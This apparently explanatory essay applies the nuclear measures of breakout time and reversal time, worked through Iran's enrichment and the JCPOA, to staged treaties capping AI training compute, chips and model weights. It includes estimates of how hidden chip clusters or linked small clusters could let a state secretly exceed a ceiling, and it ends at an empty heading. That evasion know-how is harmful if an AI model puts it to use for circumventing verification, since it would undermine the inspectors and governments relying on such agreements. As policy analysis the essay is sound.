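# Breakout time and reversibility as measures of vulnerability in staged limits on AI

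## What breakout time measures

In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is the time a state would need, once it had decided to go ahead, to produce enough material for one nuclear bomb. American officials used it to judge the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and to persuade Congress to support it. A similar measure could apply to countries that might agree to limit artificial intelligence (AI) in stages, for instance by capping the computation used to train AI systems, later taking computer chips out of use, and later still deleting the most capable models. A country that complies risks its rival breaking the agreement, openly or in secret. Its exposure depends on how soon the rival could reach a dangerous capability from what the agreement still allows (the rival's breakout time), and on how quickly either side could undo a particular limit and regain what it held before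 (that limit's reversal time). Both ideas took shape in the long dispute over Iran's uranium, where the machines and material involved could be physically measured.

### One bomb's worth of uranium

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope whose atoms a uranium bomb splits. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier U-238. A standard weapon needs uranium with about 90% U-235, and Iran would use gas centrifuges to reach that level. These are fast-spinning rotors that separate the lighter molecules of a uranium gas from the heavier ones. A single centrifuge achieves little, so engineers link them in chains called cascades, which produce an enriched stream and a depleted one, the "tails".

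Most estimates measure the time needed to reach one "significant quantity", a term used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, gives the agency's definition as roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of U-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

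The effort of enrichment has its own unit, the separative work unit (SWU), which combines the amount of uranium that goes through the machines with the degree to which they enrich it. Let F, P and T be the kilograms of feed, product and tails, and f, p and t the fraction of U-235 in each. Then:

F = P × (p − t) / (f − t), and T = F − P

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

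The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as a batch gets purer in either direction.

Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a Middle East think tank, calculated an example using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. He assumed centrifuges with a total capacity of 6,000 SWU a year, feed already enriched to 19.75%, and tails at 0.4%. The formula gives 17.70 SWU for each kilogram of 90% uranium, so a year's work yields 6,000 ÷ 17.70, or about 338 kg, containing about 305 kg of U-235. That is twelve significant quantities a year, so producing one takes about a month.

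The one-month breakout time depends heavily on the feed. Henderson also gave the SWU per kilogram for two less enriched starting materials, and the rest of this table is calculated from his figures.

| Feed (share of U-235) | SWU per kg of 90% uranium | SWU for one significant quantity | Time at 6,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 170.42 | about 4,730 | about 9½ months |
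| 3.67% | 63.29 | about 1,760 | about 3½ months |
| 19.75% | 17.70 | about 490 | about 1 month |

With the same machines, a state that holds 19.75% uranium needs roughly a tenth of the time, because it has already done nine-tenths of the enrichment work. It also needs about 130 kg of 19.75% feed for one significant quantity, and would need more than 1.5 tonnes a year to produce twelve.

The 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), restricted both Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. Before an interim agreement in 2013, Iran was running more than 10,000 first-generation centrifuges, the IR-1, and held about 200 kg of 20% enriched uranium gas. Its estimated breakout time was then two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). The JCPOA allowed Iran to enrich with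 only 5,060 IR-1s for ten years. For fifteen years, it also capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg. The Obama administration said this lengthened the breakout time to about twelve months. A rough calculation supports this. An IR-1 does about 1 SWU a year, so the permitted machines could do about 5,060 a year. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, estimated in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU.

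### What the figure leaves out

A state with a significant quantity of uranium gas must still turn it into metal, shape the core, build the other components and, if it wants to threaten distant targets, fit the bomb to a missile. The Arms Control Association reports that former US officials have said this might take Iran about a year, while an Israeli assessment leaked in 2020 estimated six months for the uranium and two years for the bomb. By early 2025 allied agencies agreed that Iran could produce the uranium quickly but still disagreed about how long the weapon would take. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports an American estimate of one to two weeks for the uranium and at least three months for a deliverable weapon, while Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, estimated fifteen days for a crude device. Much of the gap arose because the agencies were estimating the time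 to different kinds of weapon.

Critics have attacked the one-bomb standard as both too low and too high. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a US think tank, called the usual figure "nominal" breakout time. It argued during the JCPOA talks that one bomb's worth of uranium is close to useless, because a state that tests its only device has none left and a state that does not test may not convince anyone that the device works. FPRI's "effective" breakout time runs until the state has enough uranium to be reasonably sure of a usable weapon, which takes at least two or three bombs' worth. Cochran, by contrast, held that a competent designer needs so much less uranium that the IAEA should cut its significant quantity by a factor of about eight, which would reduce Henderson's month to four days. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* replies that a country building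 its first bomb would want certainty and so would not skimp on material. Anyone publishing a breakout figure has to choose whether to base it on what is physically possible, as Cochran does, or on how much risk a government would take, as Brookings does.

Centrifuges also do not perform to specification. Henderson points out that his calculation assumes they run perfectly, even though the programme has a history of sabotage. A decade of inspection reports had established what an IR-1 could do, but no such record existed for Iran's newer models. Because of that uncertainty and the mixed enrichment levels in Iran's uranium stock, estimates from the June 2020 inspection data ranged from three to six months.

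The Arms Control Association concludes that breakout time measures capacity and cannot replace a judgement about what a government intends. For example, Iran began to exceed the JCPOA's limits in May 2019, a year after the United States left the deal, and within about thirteen months its breakout time had fallen by half or more. Yet the US State Department's 2020 compliance report found no work on a weapon and no decision to build one, and Iran had been telling the IAEA about each step in advance. Breakout time is still useful because negotiators can write a limit on centrifuges into a treaty and inspectors can check it, which is not possible with intent.

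The most serious omission from an estimate based on declared machines is a hidden plant. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* notes that US intelligence considered secret facilities the more likely route to an Iranian bomb. Such a plant need not be large. Cochran quotes the safeguards specialist Marvin Miller, who estimated that a plant producing 5,000 SWU a year, enough for about one bomb, would draw less than 100 kilowatts and cover about 500 square metres, the area of two tennis courts.

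As of late 2026, nobody outside Iran can calculate its breakout time with any confidence. US and Israeli strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to be running. Iran has let no inspectors back into the bombed sites, and the IAEA does not know the exact location or status of another plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the strikes, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also cannot verify where Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium is, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports. The IAEA had assessed that stock as enough for ten bombs if enriched further. US intelligence estimates that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a finished weapon, up from three to six months before the strikes, according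 to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. That estimate is not directly comparable with the JCPOA's twelve months, which covers only producing enough enriched uranium for one bomb.

### Detection and response

Whether a year is long or short depends on what the other side has to do in it. Heinonen split that into detection time and "action time", the time it takes to bring the offender back into compliance. An agreement protects the party that keeps it only if

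breakout time > detection time + response time.

The slack, breakout time less the other two, is the response window. If it is negative, the breach succeeds before anyone can stop it.

Heinonen's estimates show how much concealment could shorten the time left to respond. If Iran broke the limits openly, he thought, inspectors would know within two weeks at worst, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. With a twelve-month breakout time, that leaves about eleven months. If Iran tried to hide a violation at a declared site, inspectors would depend on swabs for traces of enriched uranium. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round would take another month. He thought this would leave other governments three or four months. He does not say what breakout time he assumed for this case, but seven to eight months, his own estimate for the terms then reported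 in the press, would fit.

The IAEA's general detection targets are worse. Cochran compares them with the agency's own estimates of how long a state needs to make bomb components. For unirradiated bomb-grade metal, the agency estimates seven to ten days but aims to detect a diversion within one month. For low-enriched uranium, it estimates three to twelve months and aims to detect a diversion within one year. These targets apply where the agency has not been able to rule out undeclared activity, which is where they matter most. Cochran tested the short estimate against the Manhattan Project and calculated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Detection can therefore take as long as making the components, which leaves no time to respond.

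A breach can also be hard to recognise. Under the interim deal, Iran was to keep its stock of low-enriched uranium gas to roughly 7.5 tonnes. Heinonen observed that no IAEA report since had shown the stock below that level, and called this "creep-out", a slow widening of what the deal allowed. Brookings answered that the stock had gone over at times but that Iran had brought it down by each deadline. Informed readers of the same inspection record disagreed about whether Iran had violated the deal. Such a dispute adds months to detection time but does not lengthen breakout time. The FPRI described a deliberate version, in which Iran lets the stock build up while feigning trouble at the plant that converts its uranium gas or delays in shipping the gas abroad.

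The same FPRI essay disputes whether a longer window is worth much. It argues that American or Israeli aircraft would need only a few weeks to strike the plants, and that a government already racing for a bomb is unlikely to be talked out of it, so the certainty of prompt force might deter better than a year of bargaining. The essay also quotes an opposing view from the former inspector David Albright, that when time is short force is the only option left. Response time therefore depends on policy as well as logistics. A government prepared to bomb needs weeks and one that wants sanctions to work needs many months, so they need different breakout times from an agreement. Breakout time can also change during a deal. Heinonen warned that research on centrifuges ten to twenty times more efficient than the IR-1 would shorten Iran's breakout time even if Iran kept to every limit.

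### Breakout time and reversal time

Breakout time is how long a party needs to reach a new danger point, such as the first bomb's worth of uranium, while reversal time is how long it needs to return to where it stood before it accepted a limit. Under the JCPOA, Iran had to take some 13,000 centrifuges out of service and store them under IAEA monitoring. Brookings found that Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the year after, so at that pace reinstalling the stored machines would have taken more than two years. But Iran did not need all 13,000 to make a bomb. It could have kept its 5,060 permitted machines running while it added stored ones at 6,000 a year. Starting from natural uranium, with each machine producing 1 SWU per year, it would have reached the 5,000 SWU needed for a bomb in a little over eight months, compared with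 about a year using the permitted machines alone. This rough estimate ignores breakages and the time needed to re-pipe the cascades, but it shows how the reversal time of one limit affects breakout time.

People disagreed about that reversal time as well. The FPRI cited analysts who could not find even a hypothetical way of disabling centrifuges that would take more than six months to undo. Disabling had been tried only in North Korea, which reversed many of the steps faster than expected. The Brookings figure is based on a pace Iran achieved, though under sanctions and with no particular reason to hurry. A government that meant to break out could train its crews beforehand.

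The IAEA's safeguards glossary has terms for different degrees of reversibility. A "shut-down" facility has stopped operating but still contains nuclear material and could restart quickly. A "closed-down" facility has stopped operating permanently and its nuclear material has been removed, but the installation remains. A facility is "decommissioned" only when the agency has determined that the essential equipment is gone or inoperable.

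Each party to an agreement wants to be able to reverse its own cuts quickly, as insurance against cheating, and wants its rival's cuts to be permanent. According to the FPRI essay, Iran refused to destroy any centrifuge and counted removing any part it could not readily replace as destruction. It proposed instead to limit output by spinning the machines more slowly, which it could undo at once. The Americans wanted measures that Iran could not undo quickly. Their own main concession was sanctions relief, which the Trump administration withdrew when it left the deal in 2018. By then Iran had sent much of its enriched uranium abroad, out of its reach. Iran's security chief now says that no enriched material will leave the country, according to the Times of Israel's *Iran producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month*.

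Storing equipment under monitoring can be safer than destroying it, even for the side that demands destruction. Brookings argued that if Iran had to destroy its spare centrifuges, it would insist on a factory to replace the ones that wore out, and a legal factory would make a secret one easier to hide. Monitored storage was easier to reverse but gave Iran less cover for secret production.

### Chips, training and weights

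An AI model these limits would cover is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers process huge quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the outputs. The largest training runs use many thousands of specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months.

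People in the field call this computing capacity "compute". They measure a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, and they often count chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), after a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. A compute cap limits either the computation used to train one model or the chips a party may hold or use.

AI training resembles uranium enrichment closely enough for the comparison to be useful. Chips correspond to centrifuges, and FLOP accumulate over a training run much as SWU accumulate in a cascade. A party that keeps a trained model, like one that keeps a stock of 20% uranium, starts its breakout with much of the work already done. But a model's weights are a computer file, which is easy to copy and can be run by anyone with enough chips. An inspector who watches one copy being deleted therefore learns little about whether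 others remain. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Developers can also reach a given capability sooner without new chips. Researchers keep finding methods that achieve the same result with less compute, and this algorithmic progress weakens a compute cap roughly as better centrifuges weaken a cap on the number of machines. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

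A staged agreement would introduce the limits one at a time. The parties might first cap the size of training runs, then decommission a share of their chips (by sealing, storing, relocating or destroying them), and delete their most capable models only after each had checked that the other had complied. Each stage changes what a party may still lawfully hold, so each has its own breakout time. A covert breakout, which uses chips or weights that a party never declared, may take a different length of time from an open one. The parties may also complete a stage at different times. A first mover, which seals its chips before its rival has sealed any, is exposed until the rival follows, and how exposed it is depends partly on how fast it can break its own seals.

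The parties have to define the endpoint of breakout time before anyone can estimate it. For uranium, the IAEA settled on 25 kg of U-235. Critics have disputed the figure ever since, but everyone knew what it referred to. For AI, the parties would first have to name the dangerous capability and then agree on how much computation it takes.

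## Estimating breakout time for an AI limit

To estimate how soon Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb, analysts needed a target, the starting stock of uranium and the output of the centrifuges. A breakout estimate for AI needs equivalent inputs: a capability that counts as dangerous, the compute needed to reach it, the model a party may start from, and the chips it can use. It also needs an estimate of how long the party must spend on research before it knows how to build a model with that capability, an input the uranium calculation did not have.

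### The calculation

Estimates of breakout time depend on which capability is considered dangerous. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define breakout time as the time a group would need to build a superintelligence once it starts trying. They define a superintelligence as an AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, and their paper includes a draft treaty for a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. A September 2026 proposal for setting a pause by breakout time considers two other dangers: an AI that can improve itself without human help, and one that lets people carry out attacks with biological weapons. Both are probably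 closer than superintelligence, which would make breakout time shorter under the same limits.

The estimator must next extrapolate from existing models how much compute the target needs, since no physical constant supplies that figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI models. The paper's figures imply that the score rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If the parties defined the danger as a score 15 points above what a run of 10^25 FLOP can reach today, the target would need about 10^26 FLOP with today's methods.

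A party that already holds a model may have a head start. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a lawful new model provides at most 1% of the work towards a 10^26 target. The larger head start comes from models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using those with public weights. Their draft instead limits further training of any older model to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what it allows for a new one.

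A party's chips include the ones that the agreement lets it keep and any that it has hidden. The time a training run takes is then

training time = F ÷ (N × s × u)

where F is the FLOP the run requires, N the number of chips, s the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips keep up over the whole run.

Research time is harder to put into a formula, partly because research also uses chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A party that had to repeat that work would need roughly ten times the compute of the final run, while a party that could copy published methods would need much less. Breakout time is the sum of research time and training time, minus any time saved by doing them in parallel.

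### Sixteen chips and two years

MIRI's draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires inspectors' approval for runs above 10^22. Scher and colleagues check the limits against each other by asking how much training 16 unmonitored chips could do.

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. They assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. That gives:

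16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

On 16 chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes two years, a hundred times as long as a run of 10^22 FLOP. Training an older model up to its separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would take about ten weeks. Someone with 16 chips can therefore reach the monitoring threshold easily, but reaching the ban would be impractical.

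The estimate depends on its assumptions. Using 16-bit numbers raises it from two years to four. If a cheater could link a hundred of these small clusters and keep the same utilisation, the run would take a week. The draft therefore forbids linking clusters to get round the limit, and also restricts research into training across scattered sites.

Better methods also shorten the run. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 16 chips that need 104 weeks to reach a capability today would need about 35 weeks a year from now and about 12 weeks in two years. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly progress that range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. At those rates, the chips would need about 46 weeks or one week, respectively, in two years.

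A cheater who expected such progress would wait before training. With threefold yearly gains, a party that waited nearly nine months and then trained for eleven would have its model after about 20 months, compared with 24 if it started immediately. Dividing the FLOP needed today by the capacity of today's chips therefore overstates breakout time, unless the agreement also stops the research.

The two years measure how long a small undeclared cluster needs to cross a ceiling that Scher and colleagues placed below the level where they expect danger, so this is also not a breakout time as they define it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, had already used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. With the same chips and methods, reaching a superintelligence would take longer than two years, but nobody knows how much longer.

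### Where the proposals set the ceiling

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), four proposals set a numerical limit on the size of training runs. Besides MIRI's draft, they are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

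The times in the table use MIRI's assumptions about chip speed and utilisation. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out a determined state hiding sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, and the larger clusters in the table match this range.

| Proposal | Bans runs above (FLOP) | Licenses or monitors runs above (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach the ban | Time for 10,000 | Time for 100,000 |
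|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 2 years | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | 20 years | 12 days | 28 hours |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 2,000 years | 3.2 years | 17 weeks |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 2,000 years | 3.2 years | 17 weeks |

A looser ceiling lets every party lawfully come closer to the dangerous capability, so the loosest ceiling in the table is not the safest, even though a cheater would take longest to cross it. Suppose the dangerous capability needs 10^27 FLOP. Under a ceiling of 10^27, a party could lawfully train almost to that point, and its breakout time would be close to zero. Under a ceiling of 10^24, a party with 10,000 hidden chips would still have nearly all the computation left to do, which would take about three years.

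A treaty can cap computing speed as well as total FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would forbid computing faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre faster than 10^20. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes a little over three years at the first speed and just under four months at the second. The two proposals have the same ceiling on training compute, but a party that broke it while staying within the speed limit would reach 10^27 FLOP ten times sooner under Aguirre's proposal. Negotiators who want a particular breakout time have to cap the chips as well as the size of the run.

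### Setting the limit by time

The September 2026 proposal, modeled on the 2015 Iran deal, would have the parties choose a breakout time and then adjust the ceilings until they reached it, which reverses the usual order. The aim is that even a skilled and well-funded team would need at least that long to get from what the agreement permits to a dangerous capability.

Its author wants a target of two to three years, which covers the year the author thinks slow-moving governments need to respond, plus a margin for error. On this view, if negotiators overestimate the time threefold, a pause they believe gives three years is still acceptable because it really gives one, but a pause they believe gives one year is not, because it really gives four months.

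Under the proposal, the parties could reach the same target breakout time by permitting either a stronger model and fewer chips or a weaker model and more chips. In the proposal's example, a pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that permits Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips.

That exchange works if training takes up nearly all of the breakout time. By the formula, when a stronger starting model halves the FLOP still needed, halving the chips restores the original time. The exchange works less well when research takes up much of the time. In an invented example, a party needs 12 months of research and 6 months of training, and a stronger permitted model would halve both, reducing the total from 18 months to 9. Halving the chips adds only 3 months of training, which brings the total to 12. Restoring the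 full 18 months would require cutting the chips to a quarter, so negotiators who assumed a one-for-one exchange would end up with a breakout time six months shorter than they intended. Fewer chips would also slow the experiments, which would narrow the gap, but nobody has measured by how much.

The limit could also move down. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the body overseeing the pause might withdraw permission for the strongest model and fall back to the previous one, which in this proposal means destroying the stronger model's weights. If someone published the weights of a model above the limit, that body would cut the number of chips each party may hold.

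A treaty could give an overseer this power, but the parties would probably want to control it. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body may change the thresholds immediately when delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto, so a government that stood to lose more from a lower limit could block approval and let the change lapse.

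The target would also be hard to meet in 2026. The proposal's author thinks AI developers are one to two years from a system that can improve itself without human help. If so, freezing AI at its present level would not provide two to three years of breakout time, and the agreement would have to begin with reductions.

### Whether AI speeds up its own next step

The proposal calls for such a wide margin partly because of a claimed difference between AI and uranium. Half a bomb's worth of enriched uranium does not help a state enrich the other half, but a strong AI model helps researchers build a stronger one. On this account, going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than going from 60% to 80%.

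The last steps of uranium enrichment are also quick, but analysts can calculate that effect exactly, and the enriched uranium does not make the centrifuges any faster. A model that writes code and designs experiments might speed up research itself, and an estimator would have to measure by how much.

Cunningham, an economist at the AI-evaluation organisation METR, and his colleagues set out when this feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself. By "self-sustaining acceleration" they mean that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. This bears directly on a pause, because an agreement that caps chips holds one of those inputs down. Their condition is a product of three terms:

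return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to better methods > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of the efficiency of methods divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year in the estimates used, which gives a return of 1. Better methods raise the ECI as extra compute does, with a measured response of about 6.5. The remaining term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

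Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in the ECI has actually made engineers about 9% more productive. In February 2025, studies had not shown any clear gain. By early 2026, the ECI had risen by 16 points, and engineers at Anthropic reported that its models made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answer is very likely too high, so the true figure would be lower. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating on its own, though the feedback appears to be strengthening.

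That conclusion rests on a narrow margin. The 9% is an average, and if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the figure for those points would be about 17%, above the 15% requirement. The requirement is also uncertain. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite has methods improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else in their condition unchanged, that would lower the requirement to about 7%, below the measured 9%. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year. That would lower the return to research and raise the requirement.

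The developers' own measurements suggest that AI is helping more with research, but they don't show how much it speeds research up. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that the lines of code its engineers merge each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also found that its Mythos Preview model made better decisions about AI research than human researchers did 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and a company has an interest in how capable its product looks. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers less productive.

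The 15% line matters less for breakout time than for forecasts of runaway progress. A party breaking an agreement needs to reach only one dangerous capability, and AI help gets it there sooner even when that help falls well short of causing self-sustaining acceleration. If the research would have taken a year, doubling productivity cuts that to six months. The evidence therefore reasonably supports the weaker form of the proposal's claim, that a better permitted model shortens the next step, but it does not establish that each step will be faster than the one before.

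A cap on chips should weaken the feedback, because AI systems can produce ideas and code faster than a small cluster can test them. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of compute for experiments among the main reasons acceleration might stall. Some improvements may also work only at large scale. In an extreme version of their model, where methods help only if there is enough compute to exploit them, capability stops rising once compute stops growing. The same AI assistant would then be more useful to a party with 100,000 chips than to one with 1,000, which is another reason for a treaty to limit chips and models together.

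The effect also depends on the breakout's target. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration earlier in easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, than in work that depends on messy interaction with the real world. A breakout towards automated AI research could therefore accelerate as it proceeds, even if one towards a biological weapon did not.

Negotiators could not tell from a steep rise in test scores whether the feedback had taken hold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this feedback with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. He divides the extra research productivity that an improvement passes on to the next generation of models by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements grow from one generation to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Adding chips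 or researchers can produce fast progress even when the number is below 1. Progress can also still look ordinary after the number passes 1, because the growth is slow at first.

Burtsev's model also limits how fast the process can go, since an improvement affects research only after developers have built and tested the next model. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and six months between generations, the extra gain could not double in less than about ten months. He also finds that laboratories which learn from one another can together have a reproduction number above 1 even when none of them would alone. An agreement that stopped that exchange might therefore leave a lone cheater with a weaker loop than today's industry has. The model is theoretical, and Burtsev does not estimate the reproduction number of any real laboratory.

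### Why the estimate is less certain than the nuclear one

Cochran and the IAEA disagreed by a factor of about eight over its significant quantity. AI has no agreed equivalent. The proposed ceilings span a factor of a thousand, and they are not estimates of where the danger lies. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They chose a low ceiling because setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

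A state that runs its centrifuges for long enough also knows what it will get. An AI developer can forecast a model's overall test score fairly well from its training compute. That relationship has held over many orders of magnitude, although data on compute have been scarce since 2024. But the developer can't tell from the score whether the model will be able to design a pathogen or run a research project unaided. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but use compute instead because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft lets inspectors examine a model during a declared training run and halt the run if they see worrying abilities. A covert run has no inspectors, so other governments might learn what the model can do only after the cheater has it.

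New methods can also bring sudden gains. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A discovery of that size would reduce the two-year run on 16 chips to about 14 weeks. A party can apply a new training method to the chips it already has, whereas a state has to build and install thousands of better centrifuges before they make much difference.

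These errors multiply, so if the compute needed to reach the target and the number of hidden chips are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the training time is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. The estimates of Iran's breakout time in June 2020 differed only by a factor of two. The September 2026 proposal allows for an error of about a factor of three, and a single year of threefold progress in methods would use up that margin. To be sure of at least one year of actual breakout time despite a tenfold error, the parties would have to aim for an estimate of ten years.

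## How the time to respond shrinks during a pause

A breakout estimate describes a single moment, usually the day an agreement takes effect. But a pause on stronger AI models could last for years, and the countries observing it would probably keep adding chips for other uses. In the working paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how that growth affects the time one country has to respond to a secret breach by another. Gan considers two countries that stop improving their best models on the same day, when one is six months ahead. The gap stays the same as long as both comply, but the time the follower would need to close it in secret falls from twelve months to less than six over the first two years.

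Gan calls this the catch-up time. It is a breakout time with an unusual endpoint, the level at which the other country stopped, rather than a named danger such as an AI that can design a pathogen. This means he doesn't have to estimate how much compute a dangerous capability needs, but he has to assume that falling behind is itself the danger.

### Why a six-month lead can last a year

The follower in the model improves in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. In his simplest version, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a, while diffusion closes a fixed fraction of whatever gap is left, δ. If the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower catches up after

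T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

The ratio u = δG / a compares the follower's progress from copying with its own progress on the day of the halt. The leader's raw lead, G / (a + δG), is the time the follower would need to catch up if it kept its speed from that day. The follower slows down as the gap closes because there is less left to copy, so its actual catch-up time is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u times the raw lead.

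If the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is twelve, the factor is 2 and u is about 3.9. At the halt, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, and it closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. After six months the follower has covered about 69% of the distance, and the remaining 31% takes another six months. By the end, its speed is a fifth of what it was at the halt. A follower that started at the same speed but relied only on its own research would keep that speed and catch up in six months.

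Gan took the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by a group that publishes forecasts of AI development. He worked backwards from these two figures to the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion, which nobody has measured directly. He cites the group's range for the lead as four to eight months. If the catch-up time were still twelve months, a four-month lead would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%.

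### Why the window shrinks while the gap stands still

The fuller version of the model lets research speed up. Installed compute doubles every six months, whether or not the countries are pausing. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles its speed, and each country's research capacity doubles every year. Better models also make research more productive. The leader stops when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, it would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

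A follower that breaks the agreement on the first day needs twelve months to catch up. If it waits a year, it starts from the same model and faces the same gap, but it has twice the research capacity. The table gives Gan's catch-up times and the share of the follower's initial progress that comes from its own research, calculated from his parameters.

| Months of pause before the breach | Research capacity | Share from own research | Catch-up time (months) |
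|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 19% | 12.00 |
| 6 | 1.4× | 24% | 10.25 |
| 12 | 2× | 31% | 8.61 |
| 18 | 2.8× | 39% | 7.10 |
| 24 | 4× | 48% | 5.74 |

Catch-up time falls more slowly than research capacity grows, because diffusion does not depend on the follower's chips. This helps the leader less as the pause goes on. After two years, the follower's own research supplies nearly half of its initial progress, and that share keeps growing.

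A detection target that is adequate at the start of a pause can be too slow later. Suppose an agreement requires inspectors to find any breach within a year, which is just fast enough on the first day. If the follower starts a secret programme at month 12 and inspectors find it ten months later, they have met their target, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found it. Gan suggests that a longer agreement would need a detection target that tightens over time, an earlier scheduled restart or other safeguards.

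The leader also needs time to restart its own programme after a finding. The catch-up time minus this delay is the detection window, during which a finding still comes early enough to matter. Gan calls this the "response window", but it still includes the time needed for detection, so the slack left after inspectors have done their work is smaller. A leader that restarts in time keeps its lead if it then advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the model this takes only about 0.9% of the leader's compute, because Gan's follower does very little research of its own.

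### What monitoring is worth to each side

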